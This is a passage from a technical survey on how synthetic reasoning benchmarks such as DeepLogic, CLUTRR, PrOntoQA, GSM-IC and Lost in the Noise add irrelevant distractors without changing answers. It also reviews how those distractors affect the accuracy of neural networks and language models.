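The two orders also differ in where the irrelevant material comes from. In RuleTaker, it arises without planning. The proof that the lion is nice uses three of the thirteen statements in the lion theory, and the other ten are distractors. In Clark and colleagues' data, a typical proof depends on one to six of the fifteen to twenty sentences. A DeepLogic program starts with almost nothing beyond what its two queries need, so the generator has to add distractors deliberately and make sure that none of them accidentally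 proves a query that should fail.

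## Noise rules: how irrelevant material is added without changing the answer

DeepLogic's generator adds irrelevant rules to every program it produces. Cingillioglu and Russo describe the procedure in one sentence: these noise rules always have different predicates and a random structure, "while still preserving the semantics of the task". In other words, a noise rule uses only predicates that play no part in the actual problem, and every label stays the same. Their published one-step example has five lines, and three of them are noise. (The percent signs introduce comments, which are not part of the program.)

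```
g(L,S) :- x(S,L).
x(a,m).
y(X) :- r(X).       % noise
p(h).               % noise
s(t,v).             % noise

? g(m,a).  1
? g(a,m).  0
```

Because its structure is random, noise can look like the real problem. The transitivity sample depends on the rule `f(A,W) :- q(A,P), d(P,W)`, and its noise includes `s(S,F) :- x(S,A), e(A,F)`, which has the same structure. The sample for one-step negation includes the noise rule `o(N) :- not q(N)`, which also uses negation. Noise can also reuse the constants of the real problem. Training also shuffles the lines, so only the predicate names reliably distinguish noise from the rest.

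A DeepLogic program can contain other distractors. In the transitivity sample, the facts `q(d,m)` and `d(n,g)` don't help prove anything, but they use the relevant predicates. The generator adds them so that the proof of the false query `f(d,g)` almost succeeds.

### Why the labels stay the same

A false label is harder to preserve than a true one when noise rules are added. In a program without negation, a query is true if it has at least one proof, and adding lines can't invalidate that proof. A query is false only if the program contains no proof of it, so any added line might complete one.

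Backward chaining shows why DeepLogic's noise can't change the answer. To prove `g(a,m)`, a solver can only use a line whose head has the predicate `g`. The one such line reduces the question to `x(m,a)`, which only a line with the head predicate `x` can prove. The only candidate is `x(a,m)`, which doesn't match, so the query fails. The solver never uses the lines about `y`, `p` and `s`.

The same argument works for any program. Each step of the search replaces a question with the conditions of a rule whose head matches it. The search can therefore reach only a fixed set of predicates, made up of the query's predicate, the predicates in the bodies of the rules that have it as their head, the predicates in the bodies of the rules for those, and so on until no new ones appear. In the example the set is `g` and `x`. If no added line has a head predicate from the set, the search runs exactly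 as before. This also holds for negated conditions, because the solver settles `not p(x,e)` by searching for `p(x,e)`, and `p` is then in the set too.

*Logic Programming and Negation* (Apt and Bol, 1994), a survey that Cingillioglu and Russo cite, uses the term "relevance" for the property that a statement's truth is determined only by the part of the program that the statement depends on.

The noise rules only need different heads for the argument to hold. The rule `y(X) :- x(X,m)` would be safe even though it uses the real predicate `x`, because facts about `y` can't help prove anything about `g`. DeepLogic's stricter condition is easier to program, since the generator only has to avoid names it has already used.

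The more recent generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses a looser condition. A distractor rule may share predicates with the real problem in its conditions or its conclusion, as long as the other part contains only new predicates. If the new predicates are in the conclusion, the rule may apply but can only produce irrelevant facts. The paper's example is "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is small", where no other rule or fact mentions "small". If the new predicates are in the conditions, and none are negated, nothing can satisfy them, so the rule never applies. Negating a new predicate can change the answer. For example, `g(L,S) :- not w(L,S)` would make every statement about `g` true, because nothing about `w` can be derived.

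### What goes wrong when noise shares a predicate

In the one-step example, adding just the fact `x(m,a)` makes a label wrong, because the rule then proves `g(a,m)` and the query labelled 0 becomes true.

With negation, an added fact can also make a true query false. Cingillioglu and Russo's sample for this task has the following lines:

```
s(X,J) :- not p(J,X).
p(e,x).
v(V,Q) :- u(V,Q).   % noise
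o(N) :- not q(N).   % noise
t(x,e).             % noise
m(y,c).             % noise

? s(x,e).  0
? s(e,x).  1
```

For the query `s(e,x)`, the variable `X` is `e` and `J` is `x`, so the rule requires `not p(x,e)`. The program contains `p(e,x)` but not `p(x,e)`, so the query succeeds by negation as failure. If the generator had added `p(x,e)` as noise, the condition would fail and the correct label would be 0, so the stored label of 1 would be wrong.

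The noise in the sample includes `t(x,e)`, which has the right constants in the right order and would change the answer if its predicate were `p` instead of `t`. Because names and structures are random, this would happen fairly often by chance if the generator didn't keep the noise predicates separate.

### A noise rule that refers to itself

The noise rule `q :- not q`, where `q` is a new predicate with no arguments, meets the condition of different predicates, and no query depends on it. Whether it leaves the answer unchanged depends on the semantics, meaning how the solver decides which statements count as true in a program with negation.

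A Prolog-style solver that searches backward from `g(m,a)` never reaches `q`, so it returns the right answer. It would have trouble only with a query about `q`, because `q` depends on itself.

Program completion interprets "if" in a program as "if and only if". Under this reading, the rule means that `q` is true exactly when it is false. Apt and Bol point out that this makes the whole completed program inconsistent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `g(a,m)` and its negation would both count as proved.

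A stable model is a set of statements that the program reproduces when the set itself decides which negations hold. Suppose `q` is in the set. Then `not q` is false, the rule doesn't apply, and nothing produces `q`. If `q` isn't in the set, the rule applies and produces it. Neither choice works, so the program has no stable model and no query has a label. Apt and Bol use this case to show that a local uncertainty can wipe out unrelated information. They also report the computer scientist Jürgen Dix's view that every reasonable semantics should have the relevance property, which the stable model semantics lacks.

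The well-founded semantics has a third truth value, "unknown". It assigns that value to `q` and leaves everything else alone.

| Treatment of negation | Status of `q` | Label of `g(m,a)` |
|---|---|---|
| Backward search from the query | the search never ends | 1 |
| Program completion | contradictory | meaningless, since everything follows |
| Stable models | no consistent choice | none |
| Well-founded semantics | unknown | 1 |

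A solver meant to follow the stable model semantics still has this problem even if it searches only from the query. *Computing Stable Models of Normal Logic Programs Without Grounding* (Marple, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) describes a solver that works backward from the query but adds a check to every query. The check covers all rules that can lead back to their own heads through an odd number of negations, even rules the query never reaches. If the program contains `q :- not q`, the check fails, and so does `g(m,a)`.

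Such a rule can also be harmless in one program but leave another with no stable model. Marple and colleagues explain that `p :- B, not p` acts as a constraint requiring that either `B` fails or another rule establishes `p`. If a generator added `q :- r(h), not q` to the one-step example, the stable models wouldn't change, because `r(h)` isn't derivable. With `x(a,m)` in place of `r(h)`, the program would have no stable model.

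A loop with an even number of negations is less disruptive. Adding the pair `q :- not r` and `r :- not q` gives two stable models, one with `q` and one with `r`, and `g(m,a)` is true in both.

DeepLogic avoids recursion through negation because it allows no recursion, and RuleTaker's generator avoids it by discarding programs that aren't stratified. A generator that allowed recursion through negation would have to do more than give the noise rules different predicates to keep the answer unchanged.

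### Other kinds of distractor

Generators have since added irrelevant material that is closer to the real problem. The table shows several kinds, each added to the noise-free one-step program, `g(L,S) :- x(S,L)` and `x(a,m)`. None of them changes the label of `g(m,a)` or `g(a,m)`.

| Distractor | Added lines | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | `y(X) :- r(X).` `r(h).` | proves `y(h)`, which has nothing to do with the problem |
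| Connected but unused | `y(X) :- x(X,m).` | proves `y(a)` from the real fact, but no query needs it |
| Redundant second proof | `g(L,S) :- w(L,S).` `w(m,a).` | proves `g(m,a)` again by another route |
| Near-miss rule | `g(L,S) :- w(S,L).` | would prove `g(m,a)` if the program contained `w(a,m)` |
| Chain to a wrong answer | `g(L,S) :- w(L,S).` `w(V,Z) :- u(V,Z).` `u(a,c).` | proves `g(a,c)`, one constant away from the false query `g(a,m)` |

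#### CLUTRR: extra facts about the same family

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) sorts irrelevant facts by how they connect to the problem. The benchmark consists of short stories about invented families, and the task is to work out how two of the people are related. The stories never state the rules of kinship, so a network has to learn them from the training examples, as it does in bAbI.

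The generator first creates a random family with parents, children and marriages, then applies a set of kinship rules repeatedly until it has every relation between every two people. McGill University's *Introducing CLUTRR* lists fifteen rules, which the designers chose to avoid ambiguous cases such as relations by marriage. The generator then picks one relation as the answer, for example that Jim is Bob's grandfather. It works backward to facts that imply the answer by replacing a relation with two others at each step, in this case that Jim is Alice's father and Alice is Bob's mother. It turns these facts into a story by putting the names into texts that crowdworkers wrote. Sinha and colleagues collected 6,016 such texts for groups of one to three facts, and the generator joins them for longer problems. The query is the pair of names, and the answer is one of 22 relations.

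The facts needed to answer the question form a path through the family, from Jim to Alice to Bob. Noise facts form a second path, and Sinha and colleagues define three types of noise by where the second path begins and ends.

| Type of noise | Where the second path runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | shares one end with the real path and leads elsewhere | Tom is Jim's brother. |
| Supporting | begins and ends on the real path | Carol is Alice's sister. Jim is Carol's father. |
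| Disconnected | begins and ends away from the real path | Rosa is Omar's daughter. |

The name "supporting" is confusing because bAbI uses it for the facts needed to reach the answer. The facts here form a redundant second proof, in this case a longer route from Jim to Bob through Carol and Alice.

Noise leaves the labels correct for a different reason than in DeepLogic. The generator works out every relation in a family before it chooses noise facts from that family, so the added facts can't contradict the answer. bAbI's irrelevant sentences can't contradict the answer either, because they all report events from one simulation.

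#### Near-miss rules and broken proofs

*QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark for large language models, generates some of its distractors by copying a real rule and replacing one predicate with a new one. Suppose the problem depends on the rule "If someone is kind and young, they are happy". A distractor might be "If someone is kind and tall, they are happy". It has the same conclusion as the real rule, and one of its two conditions may well hold, so a reader has to notice that the text never describes anyone as tall. If the generator replaces the predicate in the conclusion instead, the result might be "If someone is kind and young, they are rich". That rule applies, but its conclusion doesn't help solve the problem.

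*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* goes further and adds nearly complete proofs of wrong answers. Each problem is multiple-choice. The generator creates a separate proof for each candidate answer, keeps one intact, corrupts one randomly chosen starting fact in each of the others, and merges everything into one context. Each wrong answer therefore keeps all its rules and all but one of its facts, so a model may have to follow several steps before it reaches the gap.

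#### PrOntoQA: one sentence that points the other way

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) present PrOntoQA, a benchmark that gives a model statements about categories and asks whether something is true of an individual. They added a distractor because they had found a flaw in their problems.

The generator begins with a chain of three to ten categories, such as cat, carnivore, mammal and vertebrate, where each belongs to the next. Categories can also have properties, such as mammals being warm-blooded. The generator assigns an individual to a starting category ("Fae is a cat") and walks up the chain for the required number of steps to reach a conclusion. It then asks whether the conclusion or its negation is true, choosing between them with equal probability. Simple templates turn everything into English. Many of the problems use invented categories, such as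 "wumpus" and "yumpus", for the same reason that DeepLogic uses random letters.

Without distractors, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, predicted the labels almost perfectly, and Saparov and He explain how it could do so without reasoning. Suppose the query is whether Sally, a cat, is a vertebrate. The generator guarantees exactly one sentence of the form "Every ... is a vertebrate" or "Every ... is not a vertebrate". A model can find that sentence and check whether it contains "not", without knowing which category the sentence is about or that Sally is a cat.

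The generator blocks this by inventing a category outside the chain and giving it the opposite property, as in "Every insect is not a vertebrate". The context now contains both "vertebrate" and "not a vertebrate", and only the chain from cat upward shows which one applies to Sally. The new rule would give the wrong answer if Sally were an insect, but nothing in the context makes her one, so the correct answer stays the same.

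PrOntoQA problems also contain a connected but unused part, the chain above the point where the proof ends. One of Saparov and He's examples shows how this part can mislead. Alex is a zumpus and therefore, four steps up the chain, a dumpus. Dumpuses are not hot, so "Alex is hot" is false. The added distractor is "Every yumpus is hot". InstructGPT was not misled by the distractor, but after correctly reaching "dumpus" it continued to the true but useless "Dumpuses are vumpuses", missed the property it needed, made up a rule, and eventually answered "True".

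### Checking the added rules by computation

The methods described so far construct noise so that it cannot change the answer. A generator can instead add random facts and rules, then use a solver to reject any that would change the answer. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems that combine rules with arithmetic. Every attribute has a number, so a fact might be that Dave's "cold" value is 4, and a rule might be that anyone whose cold value is 4 has a "tired" value of twice their cold value plus 1. The answer to a query is also a number, such as 9 for Dave's tired value.

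The generator starts from the query and builds the proof backward. It creates a rule that could produce the answer, then adds facts or further rules that satisfy the rule's conditions, until the proof reaches the required depth. A separate component then adds random facts and rules until the problem has the number of each that the user set.

Whenever the generator adds a line, it derives everything that follows from the whole collection. If any attribute of any entity would get two different values, or if a conclusion would depend on itself, the generator rejects the line and tries another. The derivation always ends because there are only finitely many possible conclusions.

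In the example, the generator would reject the fact that Dave's tired value is 5, because the rule already sets it to 9. It would also reject a rule that derives someone's cold value from their tired value, since that would make the rules circular. It would accept a rule that anyone with a cold value of 4 has an "angry" value of 3. That rule applies to Dave but isn't needed to answer the query.

This check allows distractors that share entities and attributes with the real problem, which DeepLogic's method does not. It works because Liu and colleagues' rules contain no negation, so a new line can only add conclusions, and the answer stays the same as long as none of them contradicts the old ones. With negation as failure, checking for contradictions wouldn't be enough. In DeepLogic's negation sample, the added fact `p(x,e)` contradicts nothing in the program but still changes the label of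 `s(e,x)`. A generator with such rules would have to recompute the label and compare it with the old one. RuleTaker's generator doesn't need this comparison because it computes the labels only after the whole theory is in place.

Noise that leaves the answer unchanged can still make a problem easier than intended. *Certify What You Plant* (2026) criticises generators that build a proof into a problem without checking that its steps are necessary. In the earlier two-step problem, two rules lead from the fact `rw(tz,a)` to the query `kd(a,tz)`. If random noise included `kd(X,Y) :- bn(X,Y)` and `bn(a,tz)`, the query would still be true, but it would have a one-step proof, so the problem would no longer reliably measure two-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues' check for conflicting values would miss a second proof that gave the same number, though their scoring accepts a different line of reasoning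 if it reaches the right answer. DeepLogic's noise uses different predicates, so it can't create a second proof and preserves the intended depth as well as the label.

When the distractors are free text, no solver checks that the labels still hold. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) gives a language model a problem and asks it to write a long, distracting document on the same topic, without changing the correct answer or making another one correct. This can produce much more natural distractors than any template, but an instruction is a weaker safeguard than a rule about predicates. The model could break it by accident, and someone would have to read the document to find out.

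### Why designers add distractors

Designers give different reasons for adding irrelevant material. Cingillioglu and Russo use it as one way of making test sets harder, with more irrelevant rules and longer names at each step from easy to medium to hard. They give no other reason when they describe the noise. Sinha and colleagues wanted to test robustness, meaning whether a network still gets the answer right when the story contains superfluous facts. Saparov and He wanted to remove a shortcut. Liu and colleagues wanted to make it harder for a model to locate the information it needs.

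Liu and colleagues' reason suggests a broader argument that choosing what matters is part of reasoning. This argument also applies to older benchmarks, though their designers didn't make it. Someone who consults a tax code or a medical record has to find the few relevant lines before drawing a conclusion from them. A test that supplies only those lines doesn't measure this ability.

Another argument is that a problem without distractors gives the model a hint about the proof. *QMFOL* makes this point about its own basic problems, where a model only has to combine everything in the text. Knowing that every line is needed greatly narrows the possible proofs.

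The one-step program without noise has only one rule and one fact, so a network can ignore the predicate names. It only has to detect that the rule swaps its variables, then compare the order of the constants in the fact with their order in the query. In the negation sample, the noise fact `t(x,e)` makes this strategy fail. A network that ignored predicates would treat `t(x,e)` as `p(x,e)` and wrongly predict that `s(e,x)` is false.

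But distractors can also introduce clues to the answer. For example, if problems whose answer is "true" contain more noise than those whose answer is "false", they will be longer, and a model could guess the answer from length.

### Following the names back from the query

The condition that keeps DeepLogic's labels safe also makes its noise easy to remove. The set of predicates from the safety argument doubles as a filter: work out which predicates the query can depend on, and delete every line whose head has any other predicate. Here is the filter applied to the one-step example with the query `g(m,a)`:

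1. Start with the query's predicate, `g`.
2. Find the rules with `g` in the head. The only one is `g(L,S) :- x(S,L)`, so add `x`.
3. Find the rules with `x` in the head. There is only the fact `x(a,m)`, which has no conditions, so the set is complete.
4. Delete the lines for `y`, `p` and `s`.

This leaves only the two relevant lines. The filter compares predicate names, without looking at constants or variables or deciding whether two expressions unify. Because DeepLogic's noise always has different predicates, the filter removes all of it from every program, however many noise rules there are.

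A network can ignore this noise by matching names alone, so doing it well is little evidence that the network could pick the relevant rule out of several plausible ones. Matching names doesn't give away the label, though, because the network still has to apply the rule to the right constants to tell `g(m,a)` from `g(a,m)`. Cingillioglu and Russo's network is well suited to this kind of noise because it selects rules by their heads.

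The filter can't remove distractors that share the problem's predicates. In the transitivity sample, it deletes the noise rule for `s` but keeps all four facts about `q` and `d`. Two of those facts are the decoys for the false query, and a network can rule them out only by comparing constants.

Of the five distractors added to the one-step program earlier, the filter deletes the disconnected lines and the connected but unused rule, because a rule about `y` can't help to prove `g` even if it starts from a real fact. It keeps the second proof, the near-miss rule and the chain to a wrong answer, which all have `g` in a rule head. The near-miss rule is only slightly harder to dismiss, since the program has no facts about `w`. Adding a fact such as `w(b,a)` would make it a better distractor. The rule would then prove `g(a,b)` without changing the answer to either query, and a solver would have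 to compare constants to see that the rule doesn't help.

The filter doesn't remove PrOntoQA's distractor at first, because a backward search from "vertebrate" finds both mammals and insects. Going back one more step shows that nothing in the context is an insect, and a forward search from "Sally is a cat" never reaches insects. CLUTRR uses the same relations in every story, so the filter has to follow people's names instead. Starting from Jim and Bob, it removes the disconnected facts but not Jim's brother Tom, whom a reader can rule out only after seeing that the path through him doesn't lead to Bob.

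## What irrelevant material does to accuracy

The networks that Cingillioglu and Russo trained lost accuracy on DeepLogic programs with more noise rules. A network that followed predicate names back from the query would lose no accuracy when noise rules were added. However, the noisier programs also differed in another way, so it is unclear how much of the loss the noise caused. Most experiments on distractors have the same problem, because adding irrelevant text usually changes something else as well.

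### DeepLogic's easy, medium and hard test sets

Cingillioglu and Russo's three test sets use names of up to four characters (easy), eight (medium) and twelve (hard), compared with two in training. The number of noise rules also increases at each step. The table gives mean accuracy over the twelve tasks for networks trained on all tasks together. Guessing scores 50%.

| Mean accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
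|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative Memory Attention, independent weights | 91 | 86 | 83 |
| Iterative Memory Attention, weights adding up to 1 | 90 | 81 | 75 |
| DMN | 79 | 70 | 66 |
| MAC | 81 | 70 | 63 |
| LSTM | 57 | 52 | 51 |

From the easy set to the hard set, accuracy fell by 8 points for the best network and by 18 for MAC. The two versions of Iterative Memory Attention differ only in whether the weights on the rules have to add up to 1, but their scores are one point apart on the easy set and eight apart on the hard set. The size of the loss therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the test.

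Names get longer as noise rules are added, so we can't tell from these scores how much noise alone affects accuracy. Cingillioglu and Russo suspect the longer names are the problem, because a state vector of fixed size can hold only so much about long, unfamiliar strings. One of their other tests counts against this: when they lengthened only the names on the one-step task, up to 64 characters, the networks coped. A few characters are usually enough to tell two random names apart. But this was a single easy task, and they did not test adding noise rules while keeping name length constant.

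Separating the two causes would take a grid of nine test sets, of which the published results fill only the diagonal:

| Best network's accuracy (%) | Easy set's noise | Medium set's noise | Hard set's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names up to 4 characters | 91 | ? | ? |
| Names up to 8 characters | ? | 86 | ? |
| Names up to 12 characters | ? | ? | 83 |

A generator could easily fill the other six cells by reusing the same core programs, renaming the symbols to suit the row and adding the noise rules for the column. The labels would stay correct because neither change affects the proofs. Accuracy should fall from left to right along each row if noise causes the loss, and down each column if long names cause it.

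### CLUTRR: text networks against a graph network

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly. They trained networks on clean stories that need two or three facts, then tested them on similar stories with one type of noise added. In a second round they trained and tested on the same type of noise. They ran every experiment ten times with newly generated stories.

Most of the networks read the stories as text, including one built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on ordinary English. For comparison, Sinha and colleagues also trained a graph attention network, which receives each family as a diagram instead of text, with people as points and the stated relations as lines. The table shows four of the seven networks and uses "redundant path" for the noise that CLUTRR's designers call "supporting". Guessing among the 22 relations would score about 5%.

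| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM with attention | MAC | BERT with LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 58 | 63 | 67 | 100 |
| Clean | Redundant path | 76 | 71 | 66 | 24 |
| Clean | Irrelevant | 70 | 69 | 55 | 51 |
| Clean | Disconnected | 49 | 59 | 50 | 80 |
| Redundant path | Redundant path | 67 | 65 | 57 | 98 |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 51 | 56 | 53 | 93 |
| Disconnected | Disconnected | 57 | 40 | 47 | 96 |

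The graph network scored 100% on clean stories but only 24% when the noise added a second route between the two people. A clean story forms a single chain, and the second route turns it into a loop, a shape the network's training had not included. After training on such stories it scored 98%, so its low score seems to come more from the unfamiliar shape than from a lasting inability to ignore extra facts. Sinha and colleagues write that disconnected facts caused no drop, but the network's average fell from 100% to 80%. With a standard error of 17 points, it is hard to tell whether that loss is real.

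Four of the six text networks did better when the stories contained a redundant path or irrelevant facts. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences contain clues, such as a person's gender. If the question is how Bob is related to Jim, a sentence that calls Bob someone's brother rules out "granddaughter", even though no step of the proof uses it.

Training on noisy stories helped the graph network every time but didn't reliably help the text networks. MAC, for instance, scored 59% on stories with disconnected facts after training on clean stories, but 40% after training on stories with disconnected facts. Sinha and colleagues did not train on one type of noise and test on another, which would help show whether a network has learned to ignore any facts off the path or has only got used to a particular kind of story.

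### Rules that resemble the right one

Li, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *MT R*, added if-then rules about named people to CLUTRR's stories. In one example, the story implies that Debra is Sharon's mother, and the text contains two rules:

- If Sharon's mother is Debra, then Debra's sister is Lois.
- If Sharon's grandmother is Debra, then Debra's mother is Lois.

The question is how Lois is related to Sharon. Only the first rule applies, so Lois is Sharon's aunt. The second is an interfering rule, which has the same form and mentions the same people but has a condition the story doesn't satisfy.

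Li and colleagues trained six text networks on problems with interfering rules, then tested them on problems of this simplest type with and without those rules. When the sentences were in the order of the reasoning, accuracy was 8% to 14% with the rules and 30% to 44% without them. For networks trained and tested on sentences in random order, removing the rules raised accuracy less, by 9 to 18 points.

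Part of that gain comes from the network having one less reasoning step to do. Without the second rule, everything it needs in this example is in a single sentence, which mentions Sharon's mother Debra and Debra's sister Lois. The network can treat the condition as a fact and skip the rest of the story. With both rules present, it has to work out from the story which condition holds, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of the extra step.

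### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

By 2023 researchers were running similar tests on large language models, usually without training them for the task. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, started from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. They took 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve and added one irrelevant sentence just before the question. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides, and an added sentence says that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day.

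Templates produced 58,052 such problems, known as GSM-IC. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the added sentences didn't change the answers, and tested on a sample of 4,000. The templates vary whether the sentence is on the problem's topic, whether it mentions someone connected to a person in the problem, and whether its number is similar in size to the others. The table shows results for Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, when prompted either to work step by step or to break the problem into smaller questions first (least-to-most prompting).

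| Accuracy (%) | Step by step | Least to most |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 95 | 94 |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 72 | 78 |
| Sentence on the same topic | 63 | 71 |
| Sentence on another topic | 81 | 83 |
| Mentions a connected person | 68 | 77 |
| Mentions an unconnected person | 77 | 78 |
| Number of similar size | 70 | 77 |
| Number of very different size | 75 | 78 |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most, and the size of the number in it mattered little. The drop in accuracy from the original problems is probably somewhat inflated, because Shi and colleagues selected problems the model had already solved, some perhaps by luck. This selection doesn't affect the comparisons between types of sentence.

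A stricter measure counts an original problem as solved only if the model gets it right with every added sentence. By this measure, Codex solved 6% of the problems step by step and 18% with least-to-most prompting. But when Shi and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time, and a majority vote raised least-to-most accuracy to 93%.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. They call this variant NoOp, for "no operation". In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama3-8B, a small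 Meta model, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Every model Mirzadeh and colleagues tested lost accuracy. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, dropped by more than 65%, and o1-preview, then one of the strongest models, also declined significantly. They concluded that models turn statements into operations without understanding them, for example by multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount. The errors fit that description, but they don't establish the paper's broader hypothesis that the models can't reason formally at all. A model that misjudges which facts are relevant may still reason correctly from the facts it selects.

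### Might a careful reader use the odd sentence too?

School arithmetic problems normally contain only the information needed to solve them. Someone used to them might reasonably try to use an odd sentence and decide that undersized kiwis don't count. On this view, 185 correctly answers a slightly different question, and the test partly measures how a model interprets unhelpful wording.

Shi and colleagues have some evidence that this explains part of the loss. When they added a line to the prompt telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, step-by-step accuracy rose from 72% to 78%, recovering about a quarter of the 23 points lost to the extra sentence. A general instruction to solve school arithmetic problems made no significant difference, so the improvement came from the permission to ignore things. The hint was mild, and a firmer one might have recovered more.

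Other results are harder to explain as reasonable misreading. Accuracy was still only 81% when the irrelevant sentence was on another topic, such as somebody's shoe size in a problem about tickets. Mirzadeh and colleagues also showed models eight worked NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra clause, which should have made it clear that such clauses were to be ignored. Llama-3-8B did no better than before, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information also lowered the accuracy of some children and adults.

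The objection doesn't apply to DeepLogic or similar tests, because logic determines which lines can affect the answer and a network has many training problems from which to learn this.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer, might be expected to notice that a fact is useless. *Lost in the Noise* tested seven of them on eleven existing datasets, presenting each problem alone, with a random document, with an unrelated chat history, and with a distracting document that a language model had written for that problem. A filtering step removed cases where the added text might have helped.

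The table shows two of the datasets. BBEH-Mini is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, are openly available models.

| Accuracy (%) | Plain problem | Random document | Unrelated chat | Written to distract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH-Mini: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 66 | 59 | 35 |
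| BBEH-Mini: DeepSeek-R1 | 55 | 50 | 52 | 40 |
| BBEH-Mini: gpt-oss-120b | 53 | 44 | 49 | 34 |
| AIME 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| AIME 2025: DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 70 | 69 | 41 |
| AIME 2025: gpt-oss-120b | 93 | 87 | 85 | 90 |

On the puzzles, documents written to distract lowered accuracy by far the most, halving Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On the contest problems, they greatly reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy but barely affected gpt-oss-120b's. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a difference of six or seven points amounts to about two problems.

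The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is measured on the harmonic mean of its eleven scores, which depends most on the lowest scores. One score, on a test of using software tools, fell from 10.2% to 0.8% and pulled the harmonic mean down. The ordinary average of the same scores fell from 48% to 27%, a relative drop of about 45%.

*Lost in the Noise* also reports that, with distractors present, accuracy was lower where models wrote longer reasoning. Longer reasoning may give a distractor more chances to mislead the model, but models also tend to write more on problems they find hard, which could produce the same pattern.

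These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the numbers are a record of that generation.

### Training on distractors

The graph network on CLUTRR regained accuracy on noisy problems once its training included the same type of noise, and some language models also improve when trained on distractors. Yang, Huang and colleagues built a generator called GSM-DC that adds controlled distractors to arithmetic problems (*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, 2025). The distractors affected both the models' choice of reasoning steps and their arithmetic. Training on strong distractors improved results on problems like the training data and on different ones.

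*Lost in the Noise* compares several remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The model averaged 24.6 across the eleven datasets with documents written to distract. Prompting raised this only slightly, to 25.0, and training on example solutions lowered it to 16.7. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training, raised it to 31.5 when the reward depended only on the final answer, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for identifying the useful information.

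Another approach is to make finding the irrelevant statements part of the task, which also addresses the objection about puzzled readers. SemEval, a series of shared tests for language systems, did this in Task 11 of its 2026 round. The problems are syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion is meant to follow from general statements. A system must judge whether each argument is valid, whether or not its conclusion is believable. For example, "All birds can swim, eagles are birds, so eagles can swim" is valid, though its conclusion is implausible.

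Task 11 had four parts: English, English with irrelevant premises, twelve languages, and twelve languages with irrelevant premises. Where there were irrelevant premises, systems also had to select the relevant ones. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained fairly small language models on syllogisms from their own generator, which covers all 256 traditional forms. Their results show how little irrelevant premises can matter after suitable training, at least in English:

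| Shaikh and colleagues' best accuracy (%) | No irrelevant premises | With irrelevant premises |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 100 |
| Twelve languages | 100 | 89 |

Even the simplest configuration that Shaikh and colleagues tested got 99% in English with irrelevant premises. Their multilingual result is harder to attribute to the irrelevant premises, because they used different models and training data for the different parts. Language also caused some of the difficulty, as their models scored between 84% and 88% on the original multilingual problems with irrelevant premises and 89% after machine translation into English.

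The official ranking scores can make good systems look poor. They penalise the "content effect", which averages two accuracy gaps: the one between valid and invalid arguments, and the one between plausible and implausible arguments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11 (2026)*, a paper on another team's system, gives the formula, where *Acc* is accuracy and *CE* is the content effect in percentage points:

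score = *Acc* / (1 + ln(1 + *CE*))

In the parts with irrelevant premises, the average of accuracy and a premise-selection score replaces *Acc*. For Shaikh and colleagues' simplest English configuration, this average was 98.4 and the content effect was 2.13, so the score was 98.4 / (1 + ln 3.13), or about 46, compared with 100 for a system with no errors.

### Number, position, similarity and length

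Adding a distractor increases both the number of irrelevant statements and the length of the text. Distractors also vary in where they appear and how closely they resemble the question. To isolate the effect of one of these four factors, an experiment has to hold the other three fixed.

| Factor | A comparison that isolates it | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One, five or ten distractors, with neutral filler to equalise length | DeepLogic's test sets, but names also get longer |
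| Position | The same distractor near the start, in the middle and at the end | Shuffled logic problems, where everything moves |
| Similarity | Distractors of equal length in the same place, with different content | GSM-IC |
| Plain length | The same problem with more text that resembles nothing in the question | Random documents in *Lost in the Noise* |

The evidence on similarity is the best of the four. Shi and colleagues always added one sentence in the same place, so number and position can't explain the differences between their types of sentence. The sentences differ a little in length, but hardly enough to explain an 18-point gap between topics. Because number and position never vary, GSM-IC provides no evidence on how they affect accuracy.

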